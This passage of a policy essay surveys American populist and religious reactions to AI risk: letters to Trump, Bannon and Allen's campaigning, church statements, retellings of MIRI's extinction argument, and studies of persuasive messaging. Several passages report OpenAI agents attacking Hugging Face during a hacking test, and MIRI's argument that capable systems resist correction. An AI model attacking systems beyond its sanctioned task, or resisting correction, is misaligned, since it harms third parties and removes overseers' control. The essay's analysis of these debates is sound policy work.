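That May, in a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, more than sixty Trump allies asked him to support mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before deployment, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. They compared the most powerful systems to nuclear technology and aviation, and cited their potential use in designing bioweapons and breaking into critical infrastructure. Much of the letter could have come from an AI safety organisation. But approval before deployment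 may come too late to prevent harm during testing. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

Allen is less sure of the future than his slogans suggest. In *Two Drinks with. . . Steve Bannon’s ‘Transhumanist Editor’*, Weiss (2026) reports that he speculated over dinner that sentient computers might rule people, or that an immortal Luddite politician might shut down the economy and let China take over, though he didn't expect the second. He also "proudly" placed himself in the tradition of the Satanic Panic, the 1980s scare over imaginary cults that abused children. That association makes it easy for opponents to dismiss him.

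### What would satisfy the critics

Most safety advocates would consider it a great success if researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its owners want, or if governments stopped the development of superintelligence but left today's AI alone. The table gives a rough judgement of how each outcome would affect the critics' complaints.

| Complaint | If AI reliably obeyed its owners | If governments stopped only superintelligence |
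|---|---|---|
| Private power | Worse, since the owners gain a better tool | Partly met |
| Work and family | Unmet | Partly met, though today's AI already does junior work |
| Surveillance and censorship | Worse | Mostly unmet |
| Replacing or remaking people | Mostly unmet | Partly met |
| Loss of control | Mostly met, though people could still misuse AI | Mostly met |

Safety advocates and populists strongly agree that companies building the most advanced AI should be under outside control. On jobs and speech, they have little in common beyond a shared opponent, and research that makes AI more obedient could turn them against each other. A ban on superintelligence is a better goal for the alliance because it would prevent the most extreme forms of several of the harms at issue.

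Public appearances can hide how narrow the agreement is. Barrett (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that the two men agreed in September that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. Those points are general enough to cover all five complaints.

### The case on the right against limits

Some conservatives favour AI. The commentator Ben Shapiro presents the public backlash against it as proof that "the Left hates innovation". Deseret News' *AI concern is bipartisan* (2026) answers that protecting society from harmful innovations is an especially conservative impulse. The Dossier's *Dear Conservatives* argues that people with other values are already building these systems while conservatives complain about them.

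Trump's own argument is about China. On 10 September 2026, reporters asked whether he shared the fears of AI researchers who had spoken out that week. He said he did not, and worried instead about losing a race in which America led by perhaps a year (Gil, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction*). His argument assumes that rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. It is a serious objection to America halting alone, but a weaker one to safety tests, since a few weeks of testing would use up little of a year's lead.

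In War Room's *Episode 5289* (2026), the activist Amy Kremer complained that people answer every doubt about AI by saying that America has to beat China. Bannon thinks the companies use China as an excuse, and he reminded Becker that TikTok had already beaten them in social media.

Another objection is that talk of doom helps the largest companies. In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, David Sacks warned that safety standards could be a "Trojan horse". Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that he expected a self-regulatory body, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to set voluntary standards that would later become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. Stokes likewise accuses the leading companies of telling lawmakers that AI is dangerous and that only they can be trusted with it. Bannon told NPR that he shares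 this suspicion, but he still wants the government to impose controls.

AI could be dangerous even if all three are right about the companies' motives. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit his job as a researcher at Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nicastro writes in The American Conservative that nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Coxon could be wrong, but a desire to sell Anthropic's products is a poor explanation for his resignation.

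Some conservatives also suspect that safety advocates want to control everyone else. Stokes calls effective altruism "cultlike" and "anti-democratic", and says its followers are teaching their own morality to chatbots. A better version of the objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Washington Stand essay, which also ran in The Patriot Post (2026), warns Christians against giving any administration sweeping authority over AI, because people increasingly rely on it for knowledge. It cites a 2013 report by a Treasury inspector on the IRS's treatment of 292 conservative and Tea Party groups. Congress could limit government testing to dangers such as bioweapons and hacking, and keep officials away from political speech, but nobody can guarantee that later governments would respect those limits. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would require far more government power than a testing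 law.

The two camps also disagree about who speaks for Trump's voters. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, describes four coalitions competing for the president's attention, three of them united against the fourth, which supports faster development. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* quotes a claim that those three represent more than 80 percent of the base. That claim is hard to reconcile with the April 2026 Fox News poll, in which most MAGA voters viewed AI favourably. Bannon conceded that the fourth coalition was the strongest on paper because of its connections in the White House.

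The American Conservative has also published an essay criticising both AI boosters and sceptics. It argues that each side sees something real but offers too little, and that neither smashing the machines nor racing ahead is a serious policy.

### The Dallas debate

On 9 September 2026, Allen debated Joe Lonsdale in Dallas, shortly before Trump addressed a Republican convention across town. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes the audience as hard-right.

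Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" and data centers their incubator. He argued, in terms his audience already used about immigration, that these newcomers take jobs, want a different future and get out of control. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of the last claim. *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* (Novak, 2026) reports that he also likened a data center to a mosque that residents would not want in their neighborhood.

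Allen's best argument was that a company's employees would face charges if they whispered to a child to kill himself. This supports holding AI companies liable. The argument has nothing to do with immigrants, and family-policy groups or Democrats could make it too.

Lonsdale replied that, as a founder of Palantir, he was "obsessed with civil liberties". Allen refuses to accept such personal assurances from industry executives. Lonsdale also blamed propaganda for the hostility to AI. Novak reports that he attributed the propaganda to the left, while Smith reports that he attributed it to China.

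Novak, who was not in the room and is hostile to Allen's politics, judged from the applause that the audience was evenly divided at first and moved towards Allen. Applause at one event is weak evidence about Republicans in general, though it suggests that a hard-right audience could warm to a critic of AI who also criticised the White House's robot pictures. But a safety advocate on that stage would have had to ignore the remark about mosques or object to it in front of the people Allen was winning over.

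## What churches and religious leaders have asked for

American churches have mostly asked that people stay in charge of AI and that it not harm workers, children or human dignity. These demands are milder than Joe Allen's. Many church leaders also welcome AI, and some who warn about losing control of it still want America to build it first.

These churches and religious leaders are not all on the right. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), which held a summit on AI in August 2026, is a liberal denomination. The Catholic bishops side with most Republicans on abortion but often oppose Trump on immigration. Winning a bishop's support therefore does not necessarily help a safety advocate persuade a Republican senator.

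### Who speaks for whom

The ministers who wrote to Trump in May 2025 spoke only for themselves. Johnnie Moore, who founded a public relations firm and served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, led the effort with Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Fox News counted 18 signers when the letter came out. The signers include Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Ted Peters, the theologian who had criticised clergy for following Jeremy Rifkin in the 1990s.

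The National Association of Evangelicals is an umbrella body that lobbies for denominations, churches and charities but cannot tell a congregation what to believe. It issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint. The column, about churches' growing interest in AI, mentions the statement only in passing, and the association's earlier appeals to Congress show more clearly what it wants.

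Southern Baptists adopted their own resolution on AI ethics in June 2023. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* describes the convention as the first national denomination to take a definitive position on the subject. In Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), Richard Land, who campaigned against gene patents in 1995, explains that such resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist person or institution but are a serious sign of where members agree. In June 2026 the convention passed a resolution on the importance of in-person church "amid the growth of technology" (Baptist Messenger, 2026), but it does not appear to have passed a newer one on AI itself.

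The Catholic Church has far more central authority. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter that Catholics are expected to take seriously, but it leaves them to work out which laws would follow from it. The American bishops act in politics through the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB). On 16 September 2026 the conference announced an AI task force led by Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley. He said the pope had given the church "marching orders", according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*.

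### The theology

Nearly all of these groups start from the idea in Genesis 1:26–27 that people are made in the image of God. The National Association of Evangelicals concludes from the passage that AI, and any law about it, must uphold the dignity of every person. In Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), written for ministers, Southern Baptist leaders conclude from the same verses that people are fundamentally different from machines. Yaffee's *No machine bears the image of God* (2026) reports that the mission board of Alabama's Baptists told believers much the same in November 2026.

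People who hold this doctrine can disagree about how dangerous AI is. If human worth does not depend on ability, a machine that outperforms people at everything still has no right to replace them, which is a good reason to keep people in charge. But a believer could also reason that no machine will ever rival a creature made by God, and that talk of superintelligence is therefore exaggerated. MIRI's argument is about what a system can do, so it would still apply if Christians are right that machines have no soul.

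Catholics have added a warning about idolatry. In January 2025, before Leo's election, the Vatican published a long text on AI which said that substituting a human artefact for God is idolatry. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes its warning that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or appears to. This danger arises as soon as people trust a chatbot too much, with or without superintelligence. Leo's encyclical uses the story of the Tower of Babel, in which people tried to secure their own future by building up to heaven, to warn against "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means".

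The church's teaching on work is much older than its teaching on AI. Leo XIII, whose name the pope took, defended workers' rights in an 1891 encyclical. John Paul II wrote in a 1981 encyclical that technology is an ally of work but can become an enemy when it replaces workers or strips them of responsibility. In 2024, Pope Francis asked, as Steve Bannon might have, whether AI would meet humanity's needs or enrich "the few technological giants".

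The bishops also address energy policy as a matter of stewardship, the duty to look after what God has made. USCCB guidance on ten steps for keeping AI at humanity's service includes responsible care for creation, and the bishops have warned Congress about how much water and power data centers use.

### What they want from government

The American bishops are turning the principles in Pope Leo's encyclical into requests to Congress. The Catholic column below therefore draws on the bishops' ten steps and on a letter they sent congressional leaders in June 2025. The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) and USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* both summarise that letter. "Silent" means the text contains no such request. "None reported" means only that the published summaries mention none.

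| Request | Ministers' letter to Trump, 2025 | Southern Baptist resolution, 2023 | National Association of Evangelicals, 2025 | Catholic bishops, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI development | Opposed | Silent | None reported | None reported |
| Prohibit superintelligence | Advises against machines nobody can control; requests no law | Silent | None reported | None reported |
| Protect children | Silent | Silent | Protection for "the most vulnerable" | Protection online |
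| Protect workers | Warns of a world without work; requests nothing | Silent | Names work as a concern | Human oversight of employment decisions |
| Limit weapons | Mentions only "nefarious actors" | Silent | None reported | Human oversight of weapons systems |
| Make companies liable | Silent | Silent | None reported | Accountability in general terms |

The Southern Baptists have become much more cautious about asking for bans since their 1995 resolution on patents. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports that in 2023 they asked for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, and praised the "unprecedented opportunities" that new technologies offer. A legislator could claim to follow the resolution while voting for or against almost any AI bill.

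The ministers' letter is more specific but harder to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the full text. The signers tell Trump that Divine Providence has made him the world's leader on AI. They ask him to set up an advisory council, or give the job to an existing one, whose members include "people of faith" and whose main motive is not commercial. They want America to win the AI race: "There is no alternative. We must win." They also want it to build useful tools rapidly, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

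These wishes are hard to reconcile if the race is to build superintelligence, because both can come true only if developers learn to control it before a rival builds it. MIRI would say that nobody knows how to control it now, so the ministers' own words already rule out building it. The tech right could instead quote their sentence about winning. The ministers insist that America must not win "at any cost", but they don't say what Trump should do if he has to choose between the two wishes, which is where safety advocates most need their support.

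Religious leaders who are alarmed by AI often also want the United States to develop it quickly. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who preaches that AI is part of the end times, told Mint that he agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. Pastors who preach such sermons may therefore not support campaigns for a pause.

The bishops' call for human oversight of hiring and weapons is the most concrete request in the table, but they still have to define oversight. An essay in The Blaze gives the example of a manager who cannot explain why an AI system rejected a qualified applicant. Putting the manager's name on that decision does not make anyone accountable, and neither does having an officer approve a target without knowing why the machine picked it. A loose definition of oversight would require only a signature, while a strict one would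 require AI that people can understand, which safety researchers also want.

Evangelicals have been clearest about who should write the rules for AI. On 26 June 2025, five days before the Senate vote, the National Association of Evangelicals wrote to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws. In *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, it also asked lawmakers to reject any attempt to make states' broadband access depend on their "silence" about AI. It wrote again in February 2026 in support of survivors of AI exploitation.

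Walter Kim, the association's president, has also endorsed broader principles. In October 2025, he and Johnnie Moore joined Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome to sign a statement that AI must stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) defends the statement's five principles, which begin with accuracy and transparency. He describes AI as an opportunity that people must direct toward human flourishing, because it may not lead there by itself.

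### Whether to believe the warnings of extinction

Russell Moore, who is not related to the letter's organiser, led the Southern Baptists' policy arm from 2013 to 2021. In 2019 the policy arm published a statement of principles on AI, which more than 70 faith leaders signed, according to Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (2026). Moore said at the time that no other issue kept him awake at night like technology and AI (Christianity Today (2019)).

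Moore (2026) returned to the subject within days of Trump's hoax posts, in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*. He asks why nobody cares that the chief executives of the leading AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control. He does not admire these men, but he thinks they may be right. Moore is a respected evangelical writer, but he has been a prominent critic of Trump since 2016, which makes him a poor messenger to the president's most loyal voters.

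Two Catholics who work on AI also take the warnings seriously. In *Experts*, Christian (2026) quotes Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic chatbot, calling them "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics, argues that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement.

Some British evangelicals doubt AI companies' motives for urging caution. In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, Gavin Merrifield, who runs Christians in Science, says he is "a little cynical" about companies that start urging caution just when their investments look shaky. But he adds that people outside those companies have been urging caution for years, for reasons unrelated to share prices.

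John Wyatt, a research scientist, told the same newspaper that human extinction "seems overblown", but he expects powerful AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if evil people use them. He could consistently support strict controls on who uses such agents without seeing a need to ban superintelligence. David Watts, a biophysicist, goes further and calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview", meaning the view that nothing exists beyond matter.

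Watts also argues that machines could replace humanity only with robots, which need electricity, and that people lived without electricity for millennia. If superintelligent robots did appear, he thinks they would probably split into factions and threaten one another with destruction. Neither argument is very reassuring, because billions of people now depend on electricity for food and water, and a war between superintelligent machines could kill many bystanders. His point that superintelligence isn't inevitable is better, but MIRI would agree with it, since there would be no reason to campaign for a halt if nobody could stop superintelligence.

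### Outreach to churches

Safety organisations helped to publicise two of the religious appeals. The Future of Life Institute put the ministers' letter on a website of its own, with a form for more signatures, and its representatives gave the letter to journalists. Perrigo saw this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups, though he doesn't say who drafted the letter. The institute openly hosts the letter, but an opponent could still use its role to question whether the appeal came from the churches.

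The number of signers grew from 18 to 32, though some live abroad or have no church office. One describes himself only as "Christian and father". There is no public sign that Trump created the council the signers wanted, and he signed an order against state AI laws less than seven months after their request.

The other appeal was a November 2025 letter in which 43 faith leaders opposed adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill in Congress. A coalition called Word & Wisdom (2025) led the letter, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the Washington safety groups, posted it online and promoted it. MacKenzie's *Over 40 faith leaders urge Congress not to include preemption* lists participants from the National Association of Evangelicals, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the Jewish Earth Alliance. The signers also included several rabbis and an official of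 Liberty Counsel Action, a conservative Christian lobbying group.

The faith leaders would probably disagree about abortion and about who the Messiah is, but they all agreed that states should keep the power to act. Congress did leave preemption out of that year's bill. Many others, including Republican governors, also opposed preemption, so the faith leaders can claim only a small share of the credit. Still, their letter opposed a specific clause, which at least gave legislators a request they could act on.

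AI companies have been courting churches for longer than AI safety advocates have. Church leaders and executives from firms such as Google have met for nearly a decade at the Minerva Dialogues, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of Leo's encyclical. Anthropic also lobbied the Vatican unsuccessfully to change its view on whether AI could be conscious, according to a New York Times report cited by Mint.

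On the day the American bishops announced their task force, about thirty of them met for two and a half hours with about seven experts from four technology companies. More than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and laws to protect children online.

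## How AI risk claims change in populist and religious retelling

Most conservatives who hear that AI could cause a catastrophe probably hear it from a commentator, a pastor or a politician rather than from MIRI. These speakers reach people safety advocates cannot, but they can change the argument when they retell it. Listeners may then worry about a different danger, favour a different solution, or get angry at people who did nothing wrong.

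### A four-part test

Readers can easily mistake an unfamiliar wording of an idea for a distortion of it. One can check whether a retelling has changed a risk claim by comparing four parts: who acts, by what mechanism, with what harm, and with what remedy. In MIRI's version, companies build a system more capable than people, and the system then causes the harm. The mechanism is that developers cannot choose its goals and that a capable system resists correction. The harm is human extinction, and the remedy is for governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

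A reader can test a retelling by identifying the same four parts in what the speaker said and noting which the speaker kept, replaced or left out. Two readers with opposite politics should get roughly the same answers.

A change is harmless translation if people who believe the new version would still look for the danger in the same place and support a remedy that addresses it. It is a distortion if the new remedy would not prevent the original harm, or if the speaker blames people for something they are not doing. Calling a change a distortion doesn't settle who is right, since MIRI could be wrong and a harm that a speaker adds could be real. It also doesn't imply bad faith, since a pastor preaching on Revelation may never have intended to pass on MIRI's argument.

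### A speech to national conservatives

The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, has brought together nationalist thinkers and politicians since 2019, and JD Vance made his name partly through speeches there. About 1,200 people registered for the September 2025 meeting in Washington, including many Trump administration staff. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who has followed AI for 35 years, argued in a speech there that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text.

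Miller's claims about human survival stayed close to MIRI's. He said that today's systems are networks nobody understands, that nobody knows how to align them with human interests, and that a superintelligent one could exterminate humanity. But he finds many people "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent the rest of the speech on what would happen if the industry's plans succeeded.

This changed the explanation of how AI causes harm. In the part on survival, developers cannot control what they build, but in the part on education they control it so well that AI tutors teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Miller did not contradict himself, because he said clearly that he was now assuming humanity survives. But a listener who remembered only the second half might conclude that the problem is the wrong people training the AI. The obvious solution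 would then be a conservative superintelligence, which MIRI would consider just as dangerous.

When discussing work, Miller described superintelligences as aliens crossing America's "digital borders" and warned that they would multiply faster than immigrants. Joe Allen later used almost the same comparison in his September 2026 debate with Joe Lonsdale. The underlying claim is compatible with MIRI's, because software is easy to copy and a system that can do any job could also learn new jobs. The comparison makes the claim vivid by drawing on unrelated hostility towards immigrants.

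Miller kept MIRI's remedy, asking for a global shutdown of superintelligence development enforced by regulations and treaties. He told a room of nationalists that America and China were racing off the same cliff. He also wanted a worldwide campaign to ostracise anyone trying to build superintelligence, and called such people traitors to the nation and apostates to the faith.

Miller then posted the speech on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. Kaj Sotala, a commenter, had expected to applaud an appeal to conservative values, but thought Miller was demonising people, including much of the AI safety community. Miller had said that rationalists, the community around the forum, were among those who would treat superintelligence as a god. Sotala expected that anyone who liked the talk would then distrust the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller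 replied that regulation and treaties were not enough, that moral stigma was the main social power available, and that technical safety research often just makes AI companies look responsible.

In that reply Miller wanted to stigmatise anyone "associated with" building such systems, a much larger group than those trying to build them. Oliver Habryka, another critic, pointed out that this could include people who develop self-driving cars or work on stopping dangerous AI. Miller largely agreed and said that he was not calling for violence. Forum readers saw this clarification, but the conference audience heard only the speech.

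Sotala also disputed Miller's factual claim that the big AI companies want their users' most important relationships to be with AI. He replied that OpenAI had seemed surprised by how attached some users were to an older chatbot. After another commenter mentioned Meta, he accepted that the description more or less fitted Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Miller's claim was therefore defensible for those two companies but not for the whole industry.

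### A monster, a prophecy and an evil god

In March 2026 Allen spoke to several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas, whose pastor is a longtime ally of Trump. Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* describes a slide that showed the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of a Shoggoth, a monster from a 1936 novella by H.P. Lovecraft. People who work on AI use the Shoggoth as a metaphor for how little anyone knows about what goes on inside a model, but Allen's slide used it to depict particular executives.

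He told the congregation that a "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a religion of AI, and that AI preys on children. Executives decide what their companies build, so he had some reason to blame them. But if their character were the problem, replacing them with better people would solve it, whereas MIRI's argument applies to well-meaning developers too. The slide also invites people to see its subjects as less than human.

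Gold does not report Allen asking for any specific law. Elizabeth Gomez Crocker, a Trump supporter who was there, worried about jobs and wanted AI development to slow down so that people could do more research. Many safety advocates would agree with slowing down, though she was worried about a different harm. It is unclear whether Allen persuaded her or she already held this view.

Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who doesn't want America to slow down, changed the remedy from legislation to spiritual preparation. According to Mint, he told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and linked AI surveillance to the apocalypse in the Book of Revelation. He expects to escape the worst of it in the rapture, when Christ will take believers from the earth, and he worries about people who are not ready. If the events are prophesied, preparing for them makes more sense than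 trying to prevent them by law.

Hutchinson says that when people hear others predicting doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. More warnings from experts or safety advocates could therefore frighten his congregation without gaining any support for a law. But Hutchinson doesn't encourage hostility to anyone, and he hopes that AI will find cures for diseases.

In a column for The Blaze (2026), James Poulos shifts the blame to the people giving the warnings. He says that AI "doomers" want to create an evil god so that they can save the world from it, and that they expect everyone else to give them control of the planet in return. This is partly fair to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who warn about AI while building it. It is unfair to MIRI, which Poulos also counts among the doomers even though it wants nobody to build superintelligence.

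Poulos approves of Vance's advice that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. MIRI gives the same advice but wants governments to enforce it. Poulos also quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who says companies should hold back products they are unsure about and that no new laws are necessary. Poulos doubts that markets always punish bad products and thinks moral appeals alone will not be enough, but he doesn't propose a law either. The White House's campaign against effective altruism gives his readers another reason to distrust people who ask for one.

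Religious language can support opposite conclusions about AI risk. At NatCon, Miller said AI developers had a God-shaped hole in their souls and were filling it with faith in superintelligence. The Blaze quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, using the same image in 2025. Miller thinks the developers may succeed in building it and wants to shut them down, while Sankar thinks their belief is wishful thinking. Miller also took the microphone at NatCon to berate Sankar about the AI industry.

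| Version | Who acts | Mechanism | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Companies, then the AI system | Developers cannot choose or correct the system's goals | Human extinction | Governments halt superintelligence |
| Miller | The same, with developers as secular globalists | Loss of control, then systems that work as planned | Extinction, or the ruin of education, work, marriage and religion | A global halt, plus ostracism |
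| Allen | A "tech elite" | They promote AI as a god, and it preys on users | Loss of faith, harm to children | No law reported |
| Hutchinson | AI, and people who misuse it | Surveillance, as part of a prophecy | Suffering for those who are unprepared | Spiritual readiness, without a slowdown |
| Poulos | The people who warn about AI | They try to build an evil god | Possible extinction, and control by the doomers | Builders should stop; no law proposed |

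Miller kept more of MIRI's argument than the others did, but his speech was also the most hostile to people. Hutchinson dropped MIRI's remedy but threatened nobody. Safety advocates therefore have to judge accuracy and hostility separately. Hostility also matters in practice because advocates depend on AI company employees who speak up, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Employees may be less willing to speak up if they expect the public to treat them as traitors.

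The angrier versions probably spread further. A pooled analysis of 27 studies found that each additional moral-emotional word made a political message about 12 percent more likely to be shared online. "Evil" and "traitor" are moral-emotional words, and Miller's later clarification contained few such words.

### Experiments on moral reframing

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published experiments on moral reframing in 2015. They first asked 93 liberals to write arguments for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Seventy-four percent appealed to liberal values such as fairness, and only 9 percent appealed to conservative values such as loyalty. About a third contradicted conservative values. Conservatives who wrote for liberals were just as bad at appealing to liberal values.

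They then tested arguments they had written themselves. Some participants read that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans (see also Stanford News, 2015). Others read an argument about fairness or an article about the history of skiing. Among conservatives, support for same-sex marriage was about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale after the patriotic argument than after the fairness one, and about 0.5 points higher than after the skiing article. The comparison with skiing suggests that the patriotic argument itself persuaded conservatives, but the margin of error was wide and the true effect could be close to zero.

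The "conservatives" in these estimates were only mildly conservative. The researchers' average participant leaned left, and they calculated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of that average. Such a person would score just under 5 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. Miller's audience was presumably much further right.

Later results are mixed. In two experiments with 4,138 people, a progressive presidential candidate gained support among conservatives and moderates when he presented his economic programme in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. But *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated a related experiment from *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016), and in both of its studies, appeals to conservative values did not bring conservatives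 and liberals closer together on the environment.

*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In three experiments that tested climate messages on 3,455 people, care and compassion was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages that matched a person's actual top value helped modestly. When the researchers guessed that value wrongly, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives.

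Moral arguments can also make people less willing to compromise. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral arguments about harm and freedom and practical arguments about cost both turned people against the technologies. But the moral arguments also made people see their position as a question of right and wrong, and they reduced willingness to compromise in the experiment that measured it. That might suit a campaign for a permanent ban, but it would be a problem for an alliance that needs several Republican senators to agree on the wording of a bill.

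### Tests of messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. Each of 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that warnings about misuse may need little change to appeal to conservatives.

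Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and their method ranks messages without showing whether any of them changes minds. A single sentence about extinction is also a poor substitute for the full argument. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20 percent lowered it. Soares had an interest in the result, the study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to persuasion. Still, the survey suggests that newcomers can accept the original argument when they hear it at length.

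The most direct evidence about conservatives comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the message-testing firm told its groups that Musk, Altman and Amodei had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and conservatives now also found catastrophe plausible.

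This was not a randomised experiment, and the firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an open admission that the risk sounded like science fiction. The conservatives' reaction suggests that an account of a real incident can make loss of control believable without a monster or a prophecy. It does not show that attacking the executives would have worked better than quoting them.

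The Institute for Family Studies found something similar in January 2026, when it asked voters which harms should bring AI companies major fines. Sixty-nine percent supported them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70 percent if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. The institute also asked voters whether they agreed with several quotations, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI must develop moral discernment, a result his office could not have influenced because his name was hidden. Only 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite. The milder quotation got more agreement, but the two also make different claims, so tone may not explain the gap.

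The institute found that Trump voters prefer candidates who would make AI companies liable. It ran a randomised experiment that varied a candidate's party and position on AI, but it did not test a candidate who warned about superintelligence.

Research on religious messages gives little reason to expect a sermon to change political attitudes much. In dozens of experiments since 2010, mostly on subjects other than AI, hearing a religious message moved people's political attitudes by an average of about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Endorsements by religious leaders had an equally small effect, and religious people responded no more strongly than others. The results ranged from a drop of 14 points to a gain of 31, so a particular message may still work. But the experiments mostly measured a single exposure, whereas a pastor speaks to the same people for years.

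None of this research tested the four retellings. It can show which themes people find compelling, but not what Miller's audience believed afterwards or whether Allen's slide made anyone hate AI executives. Miller considered his speech a success because he got good questions and interest from conservative media, which shows that he held people's attention.

### Whether each audience needs its own arguments

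Miller told Sotala that he wanted to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue by giving each side reasons based on its own values. He talked to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage because they care about those. He would talk to liberals about inequality between AI trillionaires and everyone else.

Feinberg and Willer's experiments give this approach some support, and explaining a danger in terms that listeners care about is sensible. But the two sides seem to share more concerns than Miller assumes. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children worked well across the population. Engagious found that men and women of both ideologies responded to the same sequence of arguments, which moved from present harms through Hugging Face to future catastrophe. It also found that calling AI "dehumanizing" appealed slightly more to liberals than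 to conservatives, although an argument about human dignity might seem likely to appeal to the religious right. A speaker who relies on stereotypes about conservatives risks the backlash that Reinero and colleagues observed.

Sotala asked what would stop liberals from deciding to support AI if they hear it described as a left-wing, globalist project. Miller posted his speech publicly, so he could not name different enemies to conservatives and liberals without each side finding out.

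Appeals to conservative values also don't require an enemy. Sotala suggested telling conservatives that even liberals, who disagree with them about so much, now worry about chatbots intruding on human relationships. This keeps Miller's concern for marriage and leaves out his accusation against the whole industry. Researchers could compare these approaches by giving randomly chosen conservatives Miller's passage on marriage, Sotala's version or MIRI's plain argument. They would then need to ask participants to explain the danger and name a remedy in their own words, because people can agree with a message and still misunderstand it. They would also need to ask how participants feel about AI researchers.

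## How the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025

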